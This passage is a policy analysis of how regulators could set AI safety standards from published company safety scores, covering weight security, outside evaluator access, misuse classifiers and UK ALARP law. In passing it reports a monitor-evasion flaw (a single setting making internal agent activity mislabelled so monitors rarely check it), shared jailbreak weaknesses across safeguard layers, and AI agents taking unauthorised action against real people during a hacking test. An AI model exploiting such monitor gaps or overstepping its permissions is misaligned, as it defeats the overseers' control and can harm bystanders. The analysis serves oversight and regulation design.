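The gap also varies widely between safeguard areas. Amazon scores 74% on weight security for nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft follows with 49%, and Anthropic and OpenAI each score 40%. On weight security, a composite would therefore require 34 points more than matching Anthropic's profile.

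On safeguards against misuse the two standards are the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all score 40%, and nobody has promised anything better.

Several criteria cover outside evaluation. Anthropic has the highest score, 50%, for letting third parties repeat its tests of what a model can do. G42 and the coding company Magic have the highest score for letting third parties vet the design of those tests, but it is only 25%, and Anthropic has 10%. The two standards are therefore identical on the first criterion and 15 percentage points apart on the second.

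#### The Future of Life Institute's six domains

The gap is much smaller in the Future of Life Institute's index. Its overall score is the average of six domain scores, each an average of the reviewers' grades. Anthropic led all six domains in the Winter 2025 edition, so the two standards were equal, although rivals had the same letter grade in several domains.

In the Summer 2026 edition, the two standards differ only because OpenAI narrowly leads Anthropic in risk assessment. Both companies got a C+ in that domain, which means a score of at least 2.3 and less than 2.7 on the Future of Life Institute's scale, which goes up to 4.3. OpenAI's lead is therefore less than 0.4 in one of six domains, and a composite of the best domain scores would exceed Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 by less than 0.07.

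The domain grades don't show that Anthropic does nearly everything best. Risk assessment alone combines six indicators, and averaging them hides the companies' different strengths. A composite of the index's 37 indicators would probably be well above 2.66, but nobody can calculate it because the reviewers grade only whole domains.

### Which developer is best overall

Anthropic's one-point lead in the SaferAI study depends on weighting the four dimensions equally. Anthropic is ahead on treatment and governance, while OpenAI is ahead on identification and analysis. To find the weighting that would reverse the order, let the first two dimensions equally share a fraction p of the total weight, and let the other two equally share the rest.

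Anthropic averages 23.5 on the first pair and 45 on the second, while OpenAI averages 30 and 36.5. If p is the weight on the first pair, OpenAI's advantage there is 6.5 × p, and Anthropic's on the second is 8.5 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 8.5/15, or about 57%. Under equal weights p is 50%, so a modest shift toward the first pair is enough to put OpenAI first.

Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI depends most on governance, where it scores 14 points higher. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% instead of 25% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. Someone who thinks committees and reporting lines matter less than knowing which dangers to look for could easily choose weights like these.

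OpenAI also comes first if the assessor ranks developers by their weakest dimension. Its lowest score is 28%, for analysis and evaluation, while Anthropic's is 21%, in the same dimension. Ranking this way makes sense if a serious failure in one area can undo good work elsewhere, but less so if strength in one dimension can partly make up for weakness in another.

Whether the regulator named Anthropic or OpenAI as the best developer would not matter much under a total match, because the two companies have equal totals at the point where the lead switches between them. It would matter a lot under a profile match. Google DeepMind, which has 12% for governance, would need 49% to match Anthropic but only 35% to match OpenAI. On analysis and evaluation, it already equals Anthropic at 21% but would need 7 more points to equal OpenAI. DeepMind would therefore have strong reason to lobby over the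 weights that decide which company leads.

#### Meta and Google DeepMind

Published rankings agree less about the companies below the top two. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute also put DeepMind well ahead of Meta in summer 2026, 2.01 to 1.32.

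Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each ranking counts. Their ranking covers only written commitments, while the other two also consider things like safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework has more explicit plans for modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

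This can't be the whole explanation. One of the Institute's six domains covers only safety frameworks, and the Institute's reviewers graded it using SaferAI's indicators. DeepMind still scored higher there, with a C to Meta's C−. Some of the change may reflect updates that both companies have made to their frameworks. But two sets of competent reviewers may also have read similar documents and disagreed about which was better.

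For a regulator, the disagreement matters more when identifying laggards than when setting the target. SaferAI and the Institute both rank Anthropic first, so a whole-developer standard would start from the same company on either ranking. But a rule for companies that scored less than half as much as the leader would apply to Meta only under the Institute's scores. Meta's 1.32 there is just below the threshold of 1.33, while its SaferAI score is well above the threshold of 17%.

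### How scoring errors inflate the composite

Part of the 20-point gap may come from scoring errors. If all twelve companies deserve exactly 50% on a criterion, but the scorer is typically off by about ten points in either direction, the highest score will probably be about 66%. The composite takes that score, then does the same on the next criterion, where a different company may be the one scored too high.

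If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of twelve scores will on average be about 1.63 standard deviations too high. Averaging these highest scores over 65 criteria doesn't remove the bias, because it is upward on every criterion, so a composite would overstate the companies' true quality by the same amount.

Scoring errors inflate the whole-developer standard much less, because the assessor adds up each company's scores before picking the best company. Errors in a company's favor largely cancel out errors against it. With 65 equally weighted criteria, the error in a company's average is smaller than the error on a single criterion by a factor of √65, or about 8. The best of the twelve averages is therefore only about 0.2 standard deviations too high. SaferAI's weights are uneven, ranging from 5% of the total for some criteria to well below 1% for others, which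 raises the figure to about 0.25.

With a typical error of ten points, the composite would be about 16 points too high and the whole-developer standard about 2 points too high. Scoring twelve equally good companies would then produce a 14-point gap between the two standards, even though none of them could improve by copying the others.

The real effect is probably smaller. The twelve companies are clearly not equally good, and when one is far ahead on a criterion, a small error won't change which is best. Many scores are also zero, the minimum, because a framework doesn't mention the subject, which leaves little to misjudge. For example, G42's framework lists the members of its risk committee, while nine of the other eleven companies score zero on that criterion. G42's 65-point lead over the next company is unlikely to be a scoring error.

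Other criteria leave more room for judgment. NVIDIA has the top score for risk culture, 75%, partly because it interviews its engineers and holds drills. Anthropic and xAI have 50%. A second scorer might well have given all three the same score. Because the scale has no step between 50% and 75%, one close decision can move a criterion's best score by 25 points. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about such boundaries, and they publish their reasons for all 780 scores so that others can check them.

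Errors may also push all of a company's scores in the same direction. If a scorer finds Anthropic's writing clear and gives it the benefit of the doubt throughout, the errors won't cancel out and the whole-developer standard will be too high as well. The estimate of 0.2 standard deviations is therefore optimistic. A separate team could test it by scoring the same twelve frameworks without seeing the first results.

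The Institute averages scores from several reviewers, which should reduce this kind of error, but small differences can still affect its published grades. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a C.

### Promises and practice

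Even accurate scores would measure only what companies promise to do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company may also do more than it is willing to put in writing.

Anthropic's framework scores 50% for letting third parties repeat its evaluations, and OpenAI's scores 25%. Yet OpenAI has the better-documented record of letting outsiders test its models. A lagging developer would look to Anthropic if it had to match the best written promise, but probably to OpenAI if it had to match the best practice.

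Empty promises distort the composite more than they distort the whole-developer standard. A company can set the composite's target on a criterion with one grand commitment that it ignores. To set the whole-developer standard, it would have to make such commitments on most of the 65 criteria, and outsiders would have many more chances to notice that it wasn't keeping them.

Tests of how models behave avoid this problem. On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. This is much closer to what a standard for misuse safeguards would need to measure. But the index can't show how well a company guards its model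 weights or how much access it gives outside testers, so it covers only one part of either standard.

At least one company has already written each provision in the peer ceiling, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear whether a practice that works for one company would work for another. The ceiling is therefore good evidence that each provision is possible for some company, but weaker evidence that a single company could adopt them all.

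### Half of the benchmark

Neither standard shows how much protection would be enough, and even the peer ceiling is only about half the marks on SaferAI's benchmark. Stelling and colleagues describe the benchmark as "aspirational" and chose it to show how far AI companies are from older high-risk industries. Half marks are therefore not simply a failing grade, and a company could perhaps be acceptably safe with less than 100%.

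But some of the missing marks are for basic measures. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so the peer ceiling on that criterion is zero. It is also zero for setting a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of a disaster of a given size. The best score for looking for kinds of danger that nobody has thought of yet is 10%. A laggard could therefore meet the composite in full while doing almost nothing about any of the three.

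The Institute's reviewers, who grade against absolute standards, reach a similar view of the leaders. A company with the best score in every domain would get a C+ overall, or at most a B−. The lowest grades are for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI share the best grade there, a D+.

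## Whether one developer can match the best in every area at once

A composite standard assumes that one company could reach the best score in every area at once. Some company has reached each score, so each is possible, but it doesn't follow that one company could reach them all. Nobody could hold both the marathon and weightlifting records, because each sport favours a body poorly suited to the other.

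The missing premise is joint feasibility, meaning that one developer can reach the best performance in every area at the same time. Published scores can't establish this. In the invented example, A, B and C have totals of 18, 20 and 19, and the composite is 27. If no developer has the people and money for more than 20 points, all three companies' scores are possible but the composite is not. If there is no such limit, and each company neglected the areas it cared less about, any of them could reach the composite. The scores are the same in both cases, so an assessor has to look at how the safeguards work and what they require.

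Let F be the set of score profiles that one developer could achieve. The inference is reliable only if, for any two profiles in F, the profile with the higher of their two scores in each area is also in F. This fails if a developer's scores can total at most 20. A's 9, 5, 4 and B's 6, 9, 5 are then both in F, but combining them gives 9, 9, 5, which adds up to 23.

Because B has already combined 6, 9 and 5, the whole-developer standard requires only the weaker premise that D could do what B does. Stelling and colleagues' caution about transferring practices applies to that premise. The composite requires both that premise and joint feasibility.

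### Four kinds of conflict

Two measures are technically incompatible if one defeats the other however much a company spends. Open weights are the clearest case. Outside researchers can freely study the internals of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro because its weights are public. If an assessor gave Moonshot the top score for evaluation access for this reason, then combined its approach with the best weight security from another developer, the resulting benchmark would require a company to both publish its weights and keep them secret.

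Other measures compete for the same staff, computing power or time. An assessor who checks safeguards two at a time can miss this conflict. If a developer's scores in three areas can total at most 20, it could score 9 in any two but not in all three. A company can often solve the problem by hiring or by taking longer, unless the whole industry is short of what it needs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that few organisations are qualified to examine a developer from the inside, and that those doing so may have to take staff off other evaluations. A composite benchmark that one lagging developer could meet might therefore be impossible for nine companies to meet at once.

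A measure may also depend on something the laggard lacks, such as its own data centres. A company that owns the building where it stores its weights can decide who enters, instead of trusting a cloud company to do so. Confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of the hardware that the machine's owner can't read, is a partial substitute. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes using it to hide model weights from cloud companies. A laggard might get much of the benefit of owning a data centre this way, provided the standard lets it match results instead of copying measures.

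Finally, a measure may conflict with a company's business model or with the law. The two cases deserve different treatment because companies choose their business models but not their legal duties. A regulator that granted exemptions for business models would reward companies for choosing ones that are hard to make safe. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used export controls to have Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. If a future order barred foreigners from using a model, its developer couldn't lawfully match a rival that lets the British government's institute test models before release.

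### Weight security and deep access for testers

The access that lets outside testers see inside a model could also help a thief. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several security risks. Someone who can read a model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and possibly its weights. Testers who study a misuse classifier also end up with a list of its weaknesses that would be useful to an attacker. Remote testing adds another risk because the developer has to send login credentials over the internet, and the tester's network may be badly protected.

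Testing on the developer's premises removes much of this conflict. Testers can use the company's devices in a secure room while the weights stay on its servers. Banks already accept a similar arrangement, in which European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable office at the bank with read-only access to relevant systems. The table shows how quickly AI companies have moved in this direction since the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June.

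| Started or announced | Developer | Testers | Time on site | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic | One person from METR | 3 weeks | Covered only part of the system that monitors internal AI agents |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | 6 days | Testers could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Six people from METR | Ongoing | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
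| November 2026 | OpenAI | Six people from Apollo Research | 4 months | Testers must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | 6 weeks | Transluce may not publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

One drawback of this arrangement is that if the tests run on the developer's servers, the developer could learn the questions and train its next model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that most proposals for secure access protect only the model's owner.

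Sealed hardware could let an outside evaluator test a developer's model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of this by OpenMined, which develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the British institute. The hardware held the model and the biology test questions, and ran only code that both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was set up. But the model was GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the questions were already public, so the trial is weak evidence that the method would work on a frontier model.

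It may also be expensive. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran three standard benchmarks in sealed hardware at 21.7 times the cost of running them on ordinary graphics chips. The cost was only about double that of an unsealed run on the same type of processor, which suggests that most of the extra cost came from doing without graphics chips and that better hardware could reduce it.

Secrecy has also become more of a problem when testers publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. The company can, however, limit the evidence METR publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.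 METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors' work. That concern is different from theft of the weights, so this episode doesn't show that deep access weakens weight security.

The limits on outside evaluators' access at OpenAI don't show that one developer can't match the best in every area, either. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) uses the same phrase for METR's access, and Anthropic has just as much reason to protect its weights. If METR's access is as broad as the phrase suggests, weight security doesn't force OpenAI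 to offer less.

Outside testers have to protect themselves too. In August, the British institute reported that its AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people during a hacking test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, and several of its teams worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. Security and testing competed for the same people for some weeks, and the testing was safer when it resumed.

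### Misuse monitoring and promises not to keep customer data

Some business customers want a guarantee that an AI company won't store what they type, but a company that investigates misuse wants to keep records. There is little evidence on how developers handle this conflict, though its basic form is fairly clear from how the systems work.

A developer could combine a strong classifier with a strict promise not to keep data, because a classifier can check a request and its answer as they pass through, then discard both. But the developer couldn't review past conversations. Somebody planning an attack might spread harmless-looking questions over several weeks, and no single exchange would trigger the classifier. Staff also need examples of successful jailbreaks to improve the classifier, and some flagged conversations to read to find out how many were false alarms.

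The two sides of this conflict could easily end up in the same composite. The Future of Life Institute's index grades user privacy and also credits OpenAI with regular reports on how it has disrupted malicious use. A company probably could not write such reports without records of what users did. A standard that combined those reports with the strictest possible privacy promise would therefore require records that the company had promised not to have.

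A developer could reduce the conflict by keeping only the conversations that its classifier flags, or only the classifier's verdict and the account it concerns. The first option weakens the promise, and the second gives investigators much less information. Confidential computing allows a stricter promise, that even the model's provider can't read what users type. A classifier could in principle run inside the same sealed hardware and block dangerous requests, but staff still couldn't review its decisions.

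The remaining conflict is mostly commercial. A developer could offer its most dangerous capabilities only to customers who accept monitoring, and promise other customers that it will keep none of their data. It would lose some sales, and a regulator can weigh that loss against the risk. The conflict is harder to avoid for customers such as hospitals, which may be legally required to keep certain information from third parties.

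### Fast fixes and long evaluations

If a developer repaired a serious jailbreak and gave outside testers the European Commission's suggested 20 business days with the repaired model before releasing it, the public would use the faulty version for another four weeks. Twenty days is also long by recent standards. In a January paper, Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. They add that a model may change so much during a long evaluation that the results no longer describe the released version.

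Much of this conflict disappears if the rule distinguishes between kinds of fixes. A developer that updates a separate misuse classifier hasn't changed the model, so it can install the update the same day without repeating a month of capability tests. For a minor update to the model itself, the January paper suggests that lighter testing may be enough, with testers sending ordinary queries and getting only basic information. Testers would get the deepest access for large jumps in ability. But someone has to decide which updates are minor, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to call most of its updates minor.

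Testing throughout development also helps. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the danger arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do such work, but the timing of the incident supports the argument. Evaluators who already know a model from its training would also need less time to check a late change. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment in their September paper, although they accept that it takes staff time on both sides.

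The remaining hard case is a flaw that a developer can fix only by retraining the model, which might create new flaws. The developer could block the affected uses until testers have checked the new version, but it would refuse many harmless requests in the meantime. No developer could meet a standard that required both an immediate permanent fix and a full evaluation beforehand.

### Safeguards that help each other

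Some safeguards are easier to do well together than separately. During the March test at Anthropic, METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting made the company's system mislabel the activity of its internal AI agents, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been unlikely to notice this. Giving the tester deeper access therefore produced knowledge that could improve another safeguard, the monitoring of internal agents. Close access can also help improve misuse classifiers, because testers can aim their attacks at a classifier's weak points and report what gets through.

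Good security can also make it easier to give testers deep access. A company with secure rooms, well-managed devices and good activity logs can let testers see more without taking much extra risk.

If safeguards often reinforced each other, companies that did well in one area would tend to do well in others. Anthropic's lead in five of the index's six domains fits that pattern. But the pattern is only weak evidence of reinforcement, because rich companies can afford to spend more in every area, and reviewers who admire a company's work in one domain may score it generously in the next.

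### A test for claimed conflicts

A regulator could ask a developer that claims a conflict to do three things:

1. Name the specific measures that conflict. "Security" and "openness" are too vague.
2. Explain the mechanism by which one measure weakens the other or makes it impossible.
3. Show that no known arrangement avoids the conflict, including arrangements in other industries.

A current dispute shows how this test would work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that none of OpenAI's outside assessors can read its internal Slack messages. Suppose OpenAI defended this on security grounds. It could easily name the measures and describe a mechanism, since staff messages probably contain trade secrets and security details unrelated to the assessment.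 But it would fail the third step, because it could give assessors read-only access to the safety teams' channels on company devices, much as banks do for their inspectors. The test would support limiting access to Slack but not banning it completely. OpenAI actually told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, which may justify a delay but doesn't identify a conflict.

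The right response to a proven conflict depends on its kind. If two measures are technically incompatible, the regulator has to choose between them or set a lower target for one. If measures compete for staff, a later deadline is often enough, but the developer should support its claim with a hiring plan, because checking measures two at a time won't reveal the problem. A developer that lacks an asset can try to reach the same result by other means. If the obstacle is a business model, the regulator can treat the lost income as a cost and need not grant an exemption.

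### Who should have to prove a conflict

Developers usually don't have to prove anything at present. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion. Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will at least report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues go further and would have developers grant any request from an evaluator unless they give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

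The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it knows its own systems and has a motive to exaggerate their limits. If the regulator had to prove that no conflict existed in a composite of 65 criteria, it would have to examine 2,080 pairs, and a company could hold up the whole standard by raising doubts about a few of them. Stelling and colleagues also argue that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against claims that the measure is impractical.

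This evidence doesn't cover the combination of safeguards, which is the strongest point in the developer's favour. A developer that is behind can't inspect its rivals' confidential systems, so it may be unable to show that none of them has found a way around a conflict. A small company may not have the staff to prove its case even when it is right. If the regulator wrongly rejects a real conflict, the company may have to install a combination of safeguards that makes its systems less safe.

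The fairest solution is probably to divide the burden of proof. The developer would name the measures it says conflict and explain how, since only it has the necessary information. The regulator would then have to identify at least one arrangement that avoids the conflict. This is much easier than proving that no conflict exists, and the regulator is well placed to do it because it sees inside several companies. If it found such an arrangement, the developer would have to explain why it wouldn't work in its own case.

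The burden of proof might also vary by area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies score badly on governance because they haven't adopted practices that banks and nuclear plants have used for decades, while some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A developer has a weak case if it claims it can't combine a risk committee with an internal audit, because many banks have both. Developers have much less experience combining the newer AI safeguards, so a regulator should have to provide more evidence that these can be combined before requiring it.

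## What the stricter standard buys in risk reduction, and at what cost

Even if developers can meet a composite standard, it may not reduce risk enough to justify the burden. In the worked example, the composite is 27 points and the best developer has 20, but the scores don't show how much closing that gap would reduce risk. That depends on whether the safeguards block separate routes to harm, form successive layers on one route, or are only as good as the weakest of them. Developers don't publish the probabilities a regulator would need to work this out, so the AI examples below use invented figures.

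### Separate routes to harm

Suppose harm can happen in two ways. A thief can steal the model's weights, or a customer can get dangerous help from the public product. Developer A guards its weights well but has a mediocre misuse classifier, while Developer B has a good classifier but guards its weights less well.

| Invented figures | Yearly risk of harm through theft | Yearly risk of harm through misuse | Yearly risk of harm through either |
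|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 6.9% |
| B | 4% | 2% | 5.9% |
| Composite | 1% | 2% | 3.0% |

The last column assumes that the two risks are independent. Over the year, A has a 99% chance of avoiding harm from theft and a 94% chance of avoiding harm from misuse. Its chance of avoiding both is 0.99 × 0.94, or 93.1%, which leaves a 6.9% risk.

The composite halves the risk from B, the best developer. These risks are small enough that the total is close to their sum, so cutting the risk of theft by three percentage points lowers the total by about the same amount whether the company's classifier is good or bad. A regulator could therefore assess each safeguard area separately.

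For a laggard, though, catching up with B reduces risk much more than going from B's level to the composite. If D has a 10% risk of harm through theft and a 12% risk through misuse, its total risk is 20.8%. Matching B's profile would cut that by 14.9 percentage points, and meeting the composite would cut it by another 2.9. If a year with harm costs society $10 billion, the first step is worth about $1.5 billion a year and the second about $290 million. The second step may also cost more per point of risk removed, because a company that has already taken the cheap measures has only expensive ones left.

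### Successive layers on one route

The composite has a bigger advantage when an attacker must get past several safeguards in a row. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon may have to get past the model's refusal training and then a classifier that checks the answer. Suppose A's refusal training lets through 5% of attempts and its classifier lets through 40% of those that reach it, so 2% get past both. B's safeguards let through 30% and 5%, or 1.5% together. A composite of A's refusal training and B's classifier lets through 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, which is one-sixth of B's rate.

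This calculation assumes that an attempt that gets past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. But a skilled attacker who can fool the model can probably also disguise the answer from the classifier. The next table shows what happens if the layers' failures overlap, while each layer, tested on its own, still lets through the same share of attempts.

| Invented figures | A | B | Composite |
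|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 2% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 1% of attempts use a trick that defeats every layer | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Every attempt that defeats the stronger layer also defeats the weaker one | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A trick that works in only 1% of attempts shrinks the composite's advantage over B from six times to less than two. In the last row the composite has no advantage. A's classifier stops nothing that its refusal training missed, so replacing that classifier with B's better one makes no difference.

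The universal jailbreaks that Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to find suggest that safeguard layers may often share weaknesses. An assessor could measure this overlap by running the same attacks against each layer alone and then against both together. Without that test, excellent scores for each layer are weak evidence that the pair is excellent.

Combining two companies' safeguards might reduce the overlap, since different teams designed them with different attacks in mind. But if every company copied the same pair, an attack that defeated one company's safeguards would work on every company's product. Neither standard would reveal this shared weakness, because both score each developer separately.

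### The weakest link

Strength in one area sometimes can't make up for weakness in another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) with an imaginary island where each citizen maintains the sea wall along one stretch of coast. A flood comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied the idea to computer systems and distinguished cases where protection depends on everyone's total effort, on the smallest effort, or on the greatest.

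Hirshleifer and Varian wrote about different people contributing to a shared defence, but the same arithmetic applies to one company's safeguards if an attacker can choose which to attack. In the example of theft and misuse, suppose a single attacker takes the easier route, so the yearly risk is the higher of the two figures. That risk is 6% for A, 4% for B and 2% for the composite. D's risk is 12%, and even a perfect classifier would only reduce it to 10%, because the attacker would steal the weights instead.

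The main objection to a total match is that it treats safety as total effort. D could catch up with B by improving only its classifiers and evaluation access, which would not help against an attacker who can steal the weights.

A profile match avoids this but can waste money. B scores 6 in weight security and 9 in misuse classifiers. If the two scales are comparable and the attacker always picks the easier target, a laggard with 6 in both would be as safe as B, so the money spent matching B's last three points in classifiers would be wasted. The composite's 9 in both areas avoids this waste but costs more.

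The weaker of weight security and misuse classifiers sets the level of protection only against attackers who could defeat either one. A foreign intelligence service might be able to steal the weights or get past the classifier, and would choose the easier option. Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot could not break into a guarded data centre, so better classifiers reduce the risk from them even if weight security is poor.

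The measures within weight security are a clearer example. Encrypting the weights on the main servers does little if a thief can copy an unencrypted backup or bribe an employee who has access. Stopping a dangerous model during training also requires every step to work, from noticing the problem to halting the job.

Third-party evaluation access reduces risk indirectly. Outside testers find faults in other safeguards, and risk falls only if the developer then fixes them. Deep access is therefore most useful when a company's safeguards have many undiscovered faults and the company acts on the results.

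### What British law means by reasonably practicable

Once a regulator has estimated how much risk a measure removes, it has to decide how much a company should pay for that reduction. British workplace safety law has a test for this. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists usually phrase as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". *ALARP* (Bampton, 2025) quotes a further part of the judgment, which requires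 the owner to make this calculation before any accident. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey added that the likelihood of the accident matters as well as the cost of preventing it.

The test favours safety because HSE tells its inspectors to presume that an employer should take a measure unless the employer can show why not. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

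Inspectors rarely need to do this calculation, because they can usually compare a firm's measures with relevant good practice. Before recognising a practice as good, HSE considers the risk, the cost and technical feasibility. Firms must then at least match that practice, and they can't use a cost-benefit analysis to argue for less. Where the hazard is serious or unusual, HSE also expects them to look for further measures and adopt any that are reasonably practicable.

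A measure isn't relevant good practice just because it is the best in its industry. HSE calls it a fallacy that a high standard becomes compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. Those employers may want to be the best at everything they do, or may have promised their staff extra protection. Inspectors should not enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

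HSE's reasoning counts against making either a composite or a whole-developer standard automatically binding, although HSE was not choosing between them. Both can base a target on a single company's practice, so a regulator that followed HSE would still have to check whether each measure was worth its cost for other companies.

HSE suggests that designers of new plants can consider leading practice by comparing their plans with the safety levels of "best practice" designs. The firm still has to decide which further measures are reasonably practicable.

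A dispute over a proposed boiling water reactor shows what can go wrong when a regulator uses one feature of another company's design as a benchmark. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), some inspectors questioned the position of the reactor's spent fuel pool. They cited as good practice a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a British plant with a fundamentally different design. One way to satisfy them would have required a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

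The Taskforce was asked to modernise nuclear regulation and looked for ways to make projects faster and cheaper, so it had reason to highlight cases where inspectors went too far. Its account is still a useful warning about composites. According to the Taskforce, some of the alternatives would have increased overall risk, even though each was meant to bring the reactor closer to a high standard that another plant had met.

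### How large a disproportion counts as gross

The usual calculation compares the cost of a measure with the value of the harm it prevents. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position from a pipeline operators' association, sets out the rule. A firm need not take a measure if:

**cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor**

In the checklist's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years. The checklist values each death at £1.25 million, each serious injury at £140,000 and each slight injury at £11,000. Multiplying the total by the chance of an explosion over the plant's remaining life gives a benefit of £8,200. With a factor of 10, the firm might have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate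 the risk.

That is a small sum for preventing 20 deaths because an explosion is so unlikely. If the chance of an explosion were 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be £8.2 million. This dependence on probability is a bigger problem for AI developers because they have far less evidence than chemical engineers about how often disasters happen.

HSE has never fixed the factor, but it has used rules of thumb. At a public inquiry into Sizewell B in 1987, it proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, since-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, used a factor of at least 10 for risks close to the limit of what is tolerable. Above that limit, the firm must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

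The rules also restrict which costs count. Under the checklist, a firm can include installation, operation, training and any shutdown needed to put the measure in place, but it must subtract whatever the measure saves. If a shutdown only postpones production, the firm can count interest on the delayed income and some operating costs, but not the income itself. By the same logic, an AI developer that delayed a release for a month of outside testing couldn't count sales it would still make later. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator*, which draw heavily on HSE's guidance, also exclude the applicant's ability to pay.

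The future of the gross disproportion test is uncertain. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found the case law inconsistent and noted that Lord Mance, in a Supreme Court judgment, had called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the law. It recommended legislation to replace the test with one of proportionality. Nail (2025) writes in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the new test would consider several aspects of the risk. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had suggested almost the same wording to the Taskforce. In March 2026 the government accepted the Taskforce's general finding that nuclear regulation was slow and overly cautious. Its reply addressed all 47 recommendations, according to UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026).

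The choice of cost test could determine how much of a composite a regulator can require. In the example of separate routes, taking D from B's level to the composite is worth about $290 million a year. If costs could not exceed benefits, a regulator could require D to spend up to that amount each year on the step. With a disproportion factor of 10, the limit would be $2.9 billion a year.

### Judging measures singly or together

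A regulator can judge the measures in a composite one by one or as a package. British guidance allows both. HSE told inspectors of hazardous installations to compare each option, "or combination of options", with the same baseline, and to require all that were reasonably practicable. The UK government similarly tells the spaceflight regulator to compare each option with the present situation, although applicants should assess their risks as a whole.

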